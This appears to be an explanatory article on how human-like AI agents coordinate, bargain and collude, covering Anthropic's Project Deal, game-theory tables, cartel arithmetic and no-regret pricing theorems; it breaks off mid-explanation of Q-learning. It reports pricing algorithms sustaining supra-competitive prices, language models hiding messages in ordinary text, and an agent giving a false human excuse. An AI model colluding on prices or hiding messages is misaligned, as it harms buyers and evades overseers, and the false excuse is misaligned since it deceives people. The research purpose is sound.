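# When AI agents that behave like humans deal with each other: coordination, bargaining and collusion

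## What human-like behaviour in machines means, and the games that test it

Software that buys, sells or sets prices for its owner increasingly deals with other software, and some of these programs make much the same choices as a person would. Game theory, experimental economics and machine learning all study how they coordinate, bargain and collude with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small working example. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. A copy of Claude then traded for each employee on Slack, the office messaging service, without a person approving any offer or deal. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand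 over the goods.

In one negotiation, two agents haggled over a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed repair. The seller's agent suggested $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to act like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Anthropic had supplied no bargaining protocol, so the idea of splitting the difference came from the model, which probably learned it from the many examples of human haggling in its training text. In another run of the market, where a smaller Claude model acted for the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

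### Three routes to human-like behaviour

A human-like agent is a machine whose choices resemble people's, whatever it looks or sounds like. A program with a human name and voice may choose its moves as a chess engine does, while an anonymous pricing script may follow a shopkeeper's rule of thumb. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review experiments and draw a similar distinction between how people respond to an agent's behaviour and how they respond to what they believe the agent is.

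The most literal way to make such a machine is behaviour cloning. A developer collects records of the situations people faced and the choices they made, trains a model to predict the choice from the situation, and lets the model act on its predictions. The model copies people's mistakes too, and records of people dealing with people don't show how to deal with a machine. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, cites several cases where this mattered. In a game where players had to sort themselves into groups, bots that had learned from human play used information less efficiently than people and adapted more slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human groups and all-bot groups. Bargaining algorithms that had learned from all-human markets adapted poorly to negotiations between people and machines.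 Driverless cars that learned from human drivers can fail to deal properly with one another and cause traffic jams. The review concludes that engineers should train machines separately for dealing with people and for dealing with other machines.

A programmer can also skip the data and write down a rule that people use, such as returning a favour, matching a competitor's price or meeting in the middle. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but two harmless rules can combine badly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues recount in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) how, in 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Simple rules can also help. In Hintze and Adami's computer model of a game in which players decide whether to pay into a shared pot, adding artificial agents that mimicked the other players lowered the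 threshold for cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues treat this as a mechanism to test in groups of people and machines, which is appropriate because the model included no people.

Language models come to behave like humans less directly, by learning to continue human text rather than from recordings of a particular game or a written rule. That text is full of people haggling, keeping promises and taking offence. Hammond and colleagues point out that such models can show human biases, including cognitive ones, and that some human tendencies are bad for negotiation. People often believe that one side's gain must be the other's loss when both could gain, and they judge fairness in their own favour. Finding out whether a given model has picked up either tendency requires measurement. In a milder example of human-like behaviour, from Project Deal, an agent arranging for its owner to spend a day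 with a colleague's dog excused a slow reply by saying that life had got busy with the move to a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human on the internet and had not fully taken on its role as an AI agent.

These routes overlap. The owner who asked for a cowboy was adding a rule to a language model, and developers train their models further after the models have learned from raw text. So agents can be more or less human-like, and an agent may behave like a person in one game but not in another.

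The opposite case is self-play, in which an agent starts with no human data, repeatedly plays copies of itself, and gradually moves towards whatever earns most. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used a pricing algorithm of this kind, built with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The algorithm settled on a strategy that people rarely adopt in comparable games. Two such algorithms may charge the same price as two cooperating human sellers, with the difference in strategy showing only when one seller departs from that price.

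It also matters how many of the parties are human-like. In a mixed market of human and algorithmic sellers, or when a language model bargains with a self-play agent, only one side may have human habits, and the other can exploit or misread them. When both sides are human-like, as in the bike sale, a shared habit can help them agree in a few messages. But their habits may also clash, and two agents that run on the same model share its blind spots. Findings about one arrangement are a poor guide to the other. The algorithm that Normann and colleagues used colludes reliably with its own copies, but it did not raise prices in the long run once people could decide whether to use it.

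### Why groups with machines differ from groups of people

Tsvetkova and colleagues describe three orders of change when machines join a human group. The first-order change is that machines act differently from people. Machines tend to be predictable, persistent, fast and precise, often have better information, and adapt less. People work from local information, settle for what is good enough, make errors and give in to social pressure. Even if people don't notice the machines, and so don't change their own behaviour, the group's outcome changes.

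Second-order differences are in how members deal with each other. People treat machines differently from other people, and machines deal with other machines, which does not happen in an all-human group. Third-order differences arise when people and machines influence each other. Merely suspecting that bots are present can change how people act, and people who have dealt with machines, or watched machines deal with each other, may go on to treat other people differently.

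Evidence on how people treat machines is mixed. People are polite to computers, return their favours and feel distress when they see someone mistreat a robot. But they also cooperate and share less with machines than with people, demand more from them and feel less guilt about exploiting them. Yasseri and colleagues call the drop in cooperation the "machine penalty". Of the experiments they describe, a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues isolates it best. Participants played many rounds with the same partner, either a person or a bot, and each side could cooperate or exploit the other. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which kind of partner they had. Bots drew out more cooperation than people did, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Because the study varied the label separately from the partner, the label must have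 caused the loss. In experiments by Makovi and colleagues, rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners whom people believed to be machines.

A perfect copy of a person would remove the first-order difference, and the penalty with it, if people did not know it was a machine. The copies in the group-formation game were far from perfect, however, and disclosure can bring the penalty back however well the agent behaves. Behaving like a human is also not always an advantage. When people in a network have to find a set of choices that fit together, bots that act with a little random noise from central positions help them find it faster, even if the participants know that they are dealing with bots. The noise moves the group out of a poor arrangement in which everyone is stuck, whereas a bot that faithfully imitated the stuck people would presumably get stuck too. Tsvetkova and colleagues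 think that such simple bots may do more good than bots that imitate people superficially and cannot learn.

In their 2024 review, they wrote that most machines in social systems did not mimic human qualities, except for malicious social bots and customer-service chatbots. Language-model agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with a language model choosing the actions, have since changed that. All 69 traders in Project Deal were such agents.

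### Coordination, cooperation, bargaining and collusion

Coordination is the problem of making choices fit together. Drivers are equally safe if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, but they are in danger if some keep left and others keep right. A convention is the solution a group has settled on when several are equally good. Cooperation also requires individuals to give something up. Each member would do better by leaving the effort to others, but all of them do worse if everyone does this.

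Two parties bargain when both could gain from a deal but they disagree about how to split the gain. Any price between the least the bike's seller would take and the most its buyer would pay leaves both better off. Haggling decides how much of the gain each one keeps, and the deal can fail if both hold out for too much.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, usually in secret. In the textbook case, a group of sellers holds prices above the competitive level and their customers pay the difference. Economists call collusion explicit when the sellers communicate and reach an agreement, and tacit when they keep prices high only by responding to each other's moves. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for software. Language models can hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. Two agents may also coordinate without any message because they have a common origin.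 And it is hard to attribute an intent to collude to a simple trading program.

Researchers study these situations with a small stock of standard games.

| Game | What the players do | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination game | Each picks an option; both gain only if the picks match | Finding a convention |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different match | Coordination with some disagreement |
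| Stag hunt | A joint action pays most but fails if one player stays away; a solo action pays less and is safe | Confidence in the other player |
| Chicken | Each prefers that the other give way; if neither does, both suffer most | Who yields |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each cooperates or defects; defecting always pays the individual more | Cooperation between two |
| Public goods game | Each pays into a pot, which grows and goes to everyone in equal parts | Cooperation in a group |
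| Ultimatum game | One player proposes a split; the other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing | Bargaining and fairness |
| Dictator game | One player divides a sum and the other has no say | Generosity without pressure |
| Trust game | One player sends money, which grows on the way; the receiver decides how much to return | Trust and repayment |
| Bertrand game | Sellers choose prices; in the simplest form the cheapest gets all the buyers | Competition or collusion on price |
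| Cournot game | Sellers choose quantities, and the total sets the price | Competition or collusion on output |

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between AI agents by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. If two agents fail to agree on the sale of a bike when both their owners would have gained from it, that counts as conflict, even if the agents were friendly throughout. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a way we don't want.

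Hammond and colleagues ran their own small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The experiment shows that two competent agents with the same goal can block each other simply because they follow the rules of different groups of humans. The failure rate can't be used to predict anything about real traffic, because the training data made the clash practically inevitable.

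Better models should help with coordination problems, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, because agents that can talk and predict each other agree more easily. Hammond and colleagues are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where the agents' incentives conflict with the result everyone else wants. A more capable agent may follow those incentives more effectively.

### A market game in numbers

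In the game that Normann and colleagues used, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. In every round, each seller picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each of the 60 computerised buyers takes one unit from the cheaper seller and pays at most 4. If the prices are equal, each seller gets 30 buyers.

At a shared price of 4, each seller earns 4 × 30 = 120 per round, and no other shared price brings in more. But a seller who drops to 3 while the rival stays at 4 takes the whole market and earns 3 × 60 = 180. If both charge 3, each earns 90. One seller's profit is then:

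| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 4** | 120 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 3** | 180 | 90 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 4 is cooperation and charging 3 is defection. A seller earns more by charging 3 whether the rival charges 4 (180 against 120) or 3 (90 against 0). But if both sellers charge 3, each earns 90, when each could have earned 120 if both had charged 4.

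When all the prices are available, undercutting continues until both sellers charge 2. If both charge 3, each earns 90, but a seller who undercuts to 2 earns 120. If both charge 2, each earns 60, and undercutting to 1 also earns 60, so neither gains by doing it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A single round has three equilibria with equal prices, in which both sellers charge 2, 1 or 0. Prices of 3 and 4 are supra-competitive because they are above these equilibrium prices.

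One argument for cooperating even in a single round applies especially to agents that run on the same model. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself could reason that the copy will choose as it does, so the only possible outcomes are 120 each or 90 each. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Hammond and colleagues list it among the possible ways for AI agents to avoid conflict, but sellers could also use it to collude.

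The more common explanation of cooperation is repetition. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's past moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating if both players made the same move in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

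Suppose both sellers play grim trigger: charge 4 until somebody undercuts, then charge 0 for good. The threat is credible, since a seller whose rival charges 0 earns nothing at any price and so loses nothing by charging 0 too. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Staying at 4 is worth

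120 + 120δ + 120δ² + … = 120 / (1 − δ).

Undercutting earns a seller 180 once and nothing afterwards. Colluding is therefore at least as profitable if 120 / (1 − δ) ≥ 180, which means δ ≥ 1/3, so this cartel breaks down only if a seller is very impatient.

The threshold for δ depends on how much a seller gains by undercutting and how severe the punishment is. At a collusive price of 3, undercutting earns 120 instead of 90, and δ need only reach 1/4. If the sellers collude at 4 but punish by pricing at 2 forever, which still earns them 60 each, δ must reach 1/2.

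The self-play algorithm punishes far more lightly. It learned a version of win-stay lose-shift: charge 4 after a round in which both charged 4, charge 1 after an undercut, and return to 4 once both have charged 1. An undercutter earns 180, then 30 in the single round of punishment, after which the high price returns. Staying at 4 earns at least as much if 120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. The experiment met this condition because each round had a 95% chance of leading to another, and in a laboratory that chance serves as the discount factor, so δ was 0.95. A rival who undercuts every time the price recovers earns 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

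The strategies respond differently to mistakes. If one of two colluding sellers accidentally types 3 instead of 4, two grim-trigger players charge 0 from then on. Two tit-for-tat players take turns undercutting each other, because each copies the other's last move. Two win-stay lose-shift players both charge 1 in the next round and return to 4 in the round after. This forgiveness is useful to a cartel, whose members will sometimes err or experiment, and Normann and colleagues stress that it emerged from the learning process, not from their own design. People rarely play win-stay lose-shift in similar games, so an agent that clones human pricing records would probably not recover from the error in the same two steps.

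## Theory: imitation and human-like learning in markets

A machine that copies human habits can make a market more or less competitive, depending on the habit. Sellers who copy whichever rival earned the most tend to compete away their profits, while those who match whatever their rivals do can end up colluding. A person who keeps moving towards prices that would have earned more can break up a cartel of algorithms, at least when the algorithms don't adapt.

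### Copying the most successful seller

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies a Cournot market in which sellers choose how much to produce without knowing anything about demand. In each round, they see what everyone produced and earned in the previous round and copy the most profitable seller's quantity. Now and then a seller picks another quantity by mistake. Vega-Redondo proved that as mistakes become very rare, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome. There the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, and in a simple market nobody makes a profit.

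Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 20 per unit, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest if each produces 25 units, which is the collusive outcome. One seller then tries 35 units, the other copies, and so on.

| Outputs | Price | Larger seller earns | Smaller seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 70 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 35 and 25 | 60 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
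| 35 and 35 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 45 and 35 | 40 | 900 | 700 |
| 45 and 45 | 30 | 450 | 450 |
| 50 and 45 | 25 | 250 | 225 |
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The move from 35 to 45 lowers the seller's own profit by 150, so a seller who cared only about its own profit would not repeat it. But it lowers the rival's profit by 350, so the larger seller comes out ahead and the rival copies it. Both sellers receive the same price and pay the same cost per unit, so while the price is above cost, whoever sells more earns more. Copiers therefore raise output past the Nash equilibrium of this market, where each produces about 33 and earns about 1,111.

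Output doesn't fall back, either. If one seller cuts output from 35 to 25 while the other stays at 35, it earns 1,000 and the other earns 1,400. The other seller therefore doesn't copy the cut, and the seller who made it returns to 35. Output stops rising at 50 each because beyond that both would sell at a loss, and the larger seller would lose more. The copiers overlook that their own output lowers the price.

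*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games with a similar structure, such as the overuse of a shared resource and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. But *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proved that the result fails if sellers' costs differ even slightly. A seller with lower costs can earn the most profit while producing a little less than the others, who then copy it by cutting their output. In the long run the market passes through every outcome in which all sellers produce the same amount. In the paper's experiment with people, however, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor.

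The theorem assumes that sellers only copy one another, but people's behaviour is more complex. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) put 120 participants into markets of four sellers for 40 rounds and paid them according to their profits. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output would be 49.5 under full collusion, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. They varied what the sellers knew. Some knew the demand and cost conditions and had a calculator for finding the most profitable response to the others' total output. Some saw what each rival had produced and earned.

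| What sellers knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Market conditions | 82.6 |
| Market conditions and each rival's results | 91.6 |
| An outline of market conditions and each rival's results | 96.4 |
| Each rival's results only | 138.9 |
| Own profit only | 93.6 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether sellers could see who was doing well. Seeing this made them produce more and earn less. The 96.4 in the third row, which leaves out one group that Huck and colleagues excluded for behaving very oddly, is close to the 99 that the theorem predicts. Participants who saw only their rivals' results made losses in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that they had not understood the situation. High output does not necessarily show imitation, since the sellers in the last row had nobody to copy and still produced nearly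 94.

Individual choices were mixed too. Of the 24 participants who had full information about both the market and their rivals, 16 moved at least part of the way towards the most profitable reply, while 6 moved measurably towards the quantity of the most profitable rival. Huck and colleagues think that a minority of copiers may have been enough to push output up. No group managed to collude. Authorities often let trade associations publish only industry totals, for fear that detailed figures will help a cartel police its members. Huck and colleagues drew the unorthodox conclusion that detailed figures can make markets more competitive, as happened in this experiment.

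### When a clever opponent can exploit a copier

In an earlier experiment, people played a Cournot game against computers that ran various learning rules. They easily beat every rule except the one that copied successful play, even though that rule ends in zero profit. This result led Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) to ask, in *Unbeatable Imitation*, whether any opponent could beat an imitator.

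Duersch and colleagues considered games between two players who have the same options and the same payoffs. One player, the copier, switches to the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. They made the opponent as strong as they could. It knows the copier's rule and first move, never errs, has unlimited patience, and wants only to maximise its total lead in earnings over the copier. They call imitation "essentially unbeatable" in a game if this total, over infinitely many rounds, never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. A weaker standard requires only that the total lead has some limit. If it has none, they call the copier a "money pump".

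The Cournot example meets the stricter standard, and a little algebra shows why. If the opponent produces x and the copier y, the opponent's lead in that round is

(100 − x − y)(x − y) = f(x) − f(y), where f(q) = q(100 − q).

After a round in which it earned less than its opponent, the copier switches to the opponent's output, x. If the opponent now moves to z, it earns f(z) − f(x) more than the copier in that round. When this is added to the opponent's lead from the previous round, f(x) cancels out. However many steps the opponent takes, its total lead is f at its last quantity minus f at the copier's first one, and rounds in which it earns less than the copier only reduce this. The largest value of f is 2,500, at an output of 50. If the copier starts at 25, where f is 1,875, no opponent can get more than 625 ahead.

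This result concerns relative payoffs. To gain its 625 lead, the opponent has to drive the price down to cost, after which neither side earns anything. The opponent would earn more by leaving the copier at 25 and taking 1,250 in every round. If the copier starts at 50, the opponent can't get it to lower its quantity. The opponent's most profitable reply is then 25, which earns it 625 while the copier earns 1,250. Duersch and colleagues cite a related result for Cournot markets: in the long run, copiers earn more on average than sellers who always choose the best reply to last round's quantities.

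The game of chicken works in a similar way. In this version, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the one who goes straight gets 4. If both go straight, they get nothing. Against a copier who starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight once and gain a lead of 3. From then on, the copier goes straight too.

In rock-paper-scissors, however, a copier can lose every round for ever. If it starts with rock, the opponent plays paper. The copier then switches to paper and meets scissors, then switches to scissors and meets rock. Duersch and colleagues proved that, in games with finitely many actions, an opponent can exploit a copier without limit exactly when the game contains a set of actions in which every action loses to another in the set, where losing means earning less than the opponent. Cournot and Bertrand markets with two sellers, public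 goods games and symmetric games with two actions contain no such set. So in many standard economic games, a simple copying agent is safe from unlimited exploitation by a much cleverer one. The proof requires that the copier can see what its opponent earned.

### From copying success to matching rivals

Laboratory studies of imitation used to stop after about 50 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds and ran 1,200 rounds in under two hours. They split the rounds into three blocks of 400, with new partners in each. The 72 participants played in markets of two or three sellers. They saw everyone's quantities and profits but did not know how quantities determined profits.

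In the two-seller markets, each seller could produce between 0.1 and 6 units. The competitive quantity was 6, the Nash equilibrium was 3 and full collusion was 0.1. Median output over the first 50 rounds was 4.54, much as Vega-Redondo's theorem would suggest. Output then fell past the Nash equilibrium without settling there, and the median in the last block was 0.28. In three-seller markets, output fell more slowly and less far, from 3.46 to 2.08, but still ended below the Nash equilibrium of 2.67.

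Friedman and colleagues estimated that in the first 50 rounds of the two-seller markets, sellers copied success, closing about 59% of the gap to the highest quantity in the market, and did not respond to the average of the others. In the last 50 rounds, they shifted to matching, closing about 32% of the gap to the others' average, and the effect of the highest quantity was no longer distinguishable from zero. Sellers also tended to continue a change that had raised their profit and to reverse one that had lowered it, which lets sellers who change their quantities in step reach higher prices together.

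In the earlier example, two sellers produce 25 each and earn 1,250 each. If one raises output to 35, a matcher follows, just as a success-copier would, so the first seller earns 150 more for one round and 200 less in every later round. With a discount factor above 3/7, the increase is unprofitable. If both sellers instead start at 35 and one cuts to 25, a success-copier sees that its rival earns less and stays at 35. A matcher cuts as well, and both sellers' profits rise from 1,050 to 1,250. Copying success therefore only raises output, until the profit is gone, whereas matching can also lower it and so rewards a seller who takes the first step towards a higher price.

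Matching is a form of reciprocity, close to tit-for-tat. A player who matches others punishes and forgives them without having worked out a punishment. In the experiment, matching required no understanding of the game. When Friedman and colleagues quizzed the participants for money afterwards, most knew that they could gain by departing from full collusion, but very few could identify the best reply at the Nash equilibrium. An agent trained on human records from this market would behave like a competitor if the records came from the first 50 rounds, and almost like a cartel member if they came from the last block, though the same people played in both.

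### One person among algorithmic sellers

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how far the market price would have to fall if algorithmic sellers had settled on a high price and one firm went back to setting its price by hand. The model is a repeated Bertrand game with N sellers, no production costs and prices between 0 and 1, in which sellers who tie for the lowest price share the sale. The market price is the lowest price on offer, averaged over many rounds. A monopolist would charge 1, and full competition would bring the price to 0.

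The algorithms play strategies that form an exact or near Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so a seller who switched strategy could gain at most about one round's profit in total. Collina and colleagues justify this by noting that developers train or prompt agents to earn as much as possible in the long run. The person "defects" from the equilibrium to a no-regret strategy.

A seller's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rivals actually charged. If the cheapest rival charges 1 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the others, a fixed price just below 0.6 would win every round and earn almost 0.6 on average. A fixed price just below 1 would win half the rounds and earn almost 0.5 on average. A seller that averaged 0.45 has a regret of about 0.15 per round. A no-regret strategy is one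 whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

The benchmark leaves out how the rivals would have reacted. A no-regret seller whose rivals all charge 1 will start to undercut them, even if this triggers punishment. When the algorithms punish by charging 0 forever, a single such seller eliminates all profit in the market. But a cartel can use a milder threat. At a price of 1, each of the N sellers earns 1/N per round. If the others respond to undercutting by charging 1/N, the undercutter can earn at most about 1/N per round from then on, so it gains almost nothing by undercutting. A person who undercuts anyway will learn to charge just below 1/N, and with ten sellers the price settles near 0.1.

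More elaborate threats could keep the price higher, but the main theorem limits how much higher if the person replaces a seller whose profit was at or below the median. The proof has four steps.

1. The sellers' combined profit per round can't exceed 1. A seller in the lower half by profit therefore earned at most 2/N in the equilibrium.
2. In an equilibrium, this seller could not have earned noticeably more by switching to a no-regret strategy. The person who takes its place and plays such a strategy thus earns at most about c = 2/N.
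3. The person has almost no regret, so no fixed price p would have earned much more than c either. A fixed price p earns p whenever all rivals charge more than p. The share of rounds in which they do so is therefore at most c/p, and high prices must be rare.
4. Adding up these shares over all values of p gives the average of the rivals' lowest price, which the market price can't exceed.

With very many rounds and finely spaced prices, the sum in the last step comes to

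market price ≤ c + ∫ (c/p) dp = c (1 + ln(1/c)), with the integral running from c to 1.

If the person replaces the least profitable seller, c is at most 1/N, and the ceiling becomes (1 + ln N)/N. This is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues give the same formula for any seller up to the median, but in that case it leaves out a constant factor and describes only how the price shrinks as N grows. For such a seller in a market of ten, the guarantee is weaker. Putting c = 2/N into the inequality above gives a ceiling of 0.52 instead of 0.33, and the looser sums in their written proof give 0.86.

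They also constructed an equilibrium in which the price after a defection equals (1 + ln N)/N. Everyone charges 1, and each seller has one designated punisher. When a seller undercuts, its punisher starts charging random prices, drawn so that the defector earns about the same whatever price it tries, but slightly more just below 1. The defector settles just below 1, the other sellers stay at 1, and the average lowest price in a market of ten sellers is 0.33.

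The condition about median profit matters because Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one favoured seller charges just below 1 and takes every sale, while the rest charge 1 and threaten only each other. If a person replaces the favoured seller, the price stays near 1. They infer that a regulator who wants to break up a cartel may have more success auditing the less profitable sellers than concentrating on the most profitable.

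With two or more people in the market, the theorem needs no assumption about who they replace or what the algorithms do. Call the market price D and the number of people M. The sellers' profits add up to D, so at least one person earns no more than D/M. Putting c = D/M into the inequality gives D ≤ (D/M)(1 + ln(M/D)), which rearranges to

D ≤ M / e^(M−1).

The ceiling is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five, however many algorithms there are. Collina and colleagues proved that no lower ceiling holds in general.

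### Algorithms that adapt to the person

In the results above, the algorithms keep to the strategies their owners chose before anyone defected. Collina and colleagues then let the algorithms form a new equilibrium after the defection, given who defected and what strategy that person plays. This reverses the result, and the price can stay near 1 in a market of any size.

The algorithms charge 1, punish each other for undercutting and ignore the person. The person learns to charge just below 1 and takes the whole market. This could not happen under the old equilibrium, because the threats that sustained the cartel also limited what a defector could earn. Once the algorithms account for one seller undercutting them whatever they do, they no longer need to deter that seller.

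The members of this cartel sell nothing. Any of them could undercut the person and make one sale before the punishment started, and the arrangement counts as an equilibrium only because the definition ignores a one-off gain of that size. Collina and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for markets of at least four sellers, in which one algorithm sets random prices to compete with the person while the others stay at 1. The algorithms together then keep a share of the profit that doesn't vanish as the market grows. These constructions prove that high prices can survive a defection, but not that algorithms would find such an arrangement by themselves.

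In practice, it matters whether an agent's strategy is fixed when it meets the person. Collina and colleagues regard a trained pricing policy, or a language model with a given prompt, as fixed, but add that more capable language models might eventually detect a defector and adapt.

### Why two sellers are different

Collusion can persist in a two-seller market where one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, even without adaptation or threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one firm installs a no-regret pricing algorithm and a second firm then enters and looks for the most profitable way to price against it. The paper proves that both firms earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would earn. This holds even if the second firm is not especially good at optimising, as long as it earns at least as much as it would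 by pricing at random.

The second firm can draw its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, without reacting to the first. Suppose it charges a price of 1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise something between 0.37 and 1, spread out so that any price in this range earns the no-regret seller about 0.37 on average. If the distribution is then tilted slightly towards high prices, the no-regret seller settles just below 1. It wins the 37% of rounds in which its rival charges 1, and earns about 0.37 on average. The rival wins the other rounds at an average price of 0.58, and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, or 2/e, which is the level that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found in their numerical work, though their formal proofs guarantee a lower one.

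Neither firm threatens the other, because the second firm's prices don't depend on what the first one does. The first firm also meets its own standard, since no fixed price would have earned it more, so it has no strong reason to replace its algorithm.

The inequality from the previous theorem explains why high prices are harder to sustain in a larger market. A no-regret seller tolerates its rivals' high prices only if it earns a decent profit itself. With two sellers, the less profitable one can earn up to half the total, and the ceiling is 0.85. With ten, the least profitable can earn at most a tenth. The two-seller result, that prices may stay above the competitive level, also depends on one seller being a learner and the other an optimiser. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms of a type they call mean-based, prices fall to the competitive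 level.

Economists disagree about what to call this. Many, including Harrington and Calvano and colleagues, reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding and punishing each other, and by that definition there is no collusion here. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition may have to widen. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the term to any supra-competitive price that algorithms produce, but acknowledges the opposing view that some high prices result from one firm's actions rather than a joint effort. The choice of definition matters for regulation, because a rule that banned threats would leave the buyers in this example paying 0.74.

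### Do people play no-regret strategies?

Collina and colleagues assume that a person who sets prices by hand behaves like a no-regret learner. They took this assumption from research on auctions and did not test it. One rough check is to compare what sellers in the Cournot experiments earned with what a better fixed quantity would have earned them against the same rivals.

The assumption fits the participants in Huck and colleagues' experiment who knew the market and had the calculator well. Their total output averaged 82.6 in the last 20 rounds. If the four sellers had shared this equally, each would have earned about 339 per round, compared with about 344 from the best alternative quantity, a regret of little more than 1%.

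It does badly for those who had only an outline of the market but saw their rivals' results. With their average output again split equally, each seller would have earned about 62, but could have earned about 178 by producing much less. People who copy success can therefore have high regret in the technical sense.

Even experienced sellers can have large regret. In the last block of Friedman and colleagues' experiment, median output was 0.28. If two sellers both produce that amount, each earns about 67 points per round. A seller who produced about 1.6 while the rival stayed at 0.28 would earn about 96. By the definition, these sellers had large regret after more than 800 rounds, but they were right to accept it, because a rival who matches their output would not have stayed at 0.28. These figures are calculated from averages and medians, so they are only indicative, and none of the experiments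 included algorithmic sellers.

They matter for the theorem because the price falls only if the person undercuts. A success-copier who enters a market where ten sellers all charge 1 and earn the same has nobody more successful to copy, so the newcomer also charges 1. A matcher charges 1 because everyone else does. Neither would set off the algorithms' threats except by accident or out of curiosity. In Collina and colleagues' model, the person who breaks the cartel tries a lower price, notices that it sells more, and keeps going.

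## Simulations of agents that learn only from each other

Q-learning algorithms also try lower prices and record what they earn, but when two of them learn in the same market, they usually end up charging well above the competitive price. They aren't human-like, because they learn without records of human pricing or a rule that people use, so they are a useful comparison for agents that are. Economists disagree about whether such algorithms collude or never discover how much they could gain by undercutting.

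### How Q-learning works

The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. In a pricing game, the state is usually the prices the two sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the seller's next price. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards.

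After each round, the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state]

Here s is the state, a is the action and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result shifts the estimate.

Take the earlier market with 60 buyers and prices from 0 to 5, and let δ be 0.95. Both sellers have been charging 4. One is a Q-learner with α = 0.15. The other plays win-stay lose-shift: it charges 1 after an undercut and returns to 4 once both have charged 1. The Q-learner correctly values staying at 4 at 2,400, which is what 120 per round is worth in total, but it overvalues charging 3, at 2,500. So it charges 3 and earns 180. The best it can do next is to charge 1 for a round, earn 30 and go back to 4, which is worth 30 + 0.95 × 2,400 = 2,310. If the table already holds that figure,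 the new estimate for charging 3 is

0.85 × 2,500 + 0.15 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,310) ≈ 2,481.

This is still above 2,400, so the algorithm will undercut again the next time both sellers charge 4. If nothing else in the table changes, it takes ten such trials before charging 3 looks worse than charging 4, and those trials correct only one of the table's 216 cells.

An algorithm that always chose the action with the highest estimated value would never retry an action it had wrongly underestimated. Programmers therefore make algorithms explore by choosing a random action with a probability that starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0.

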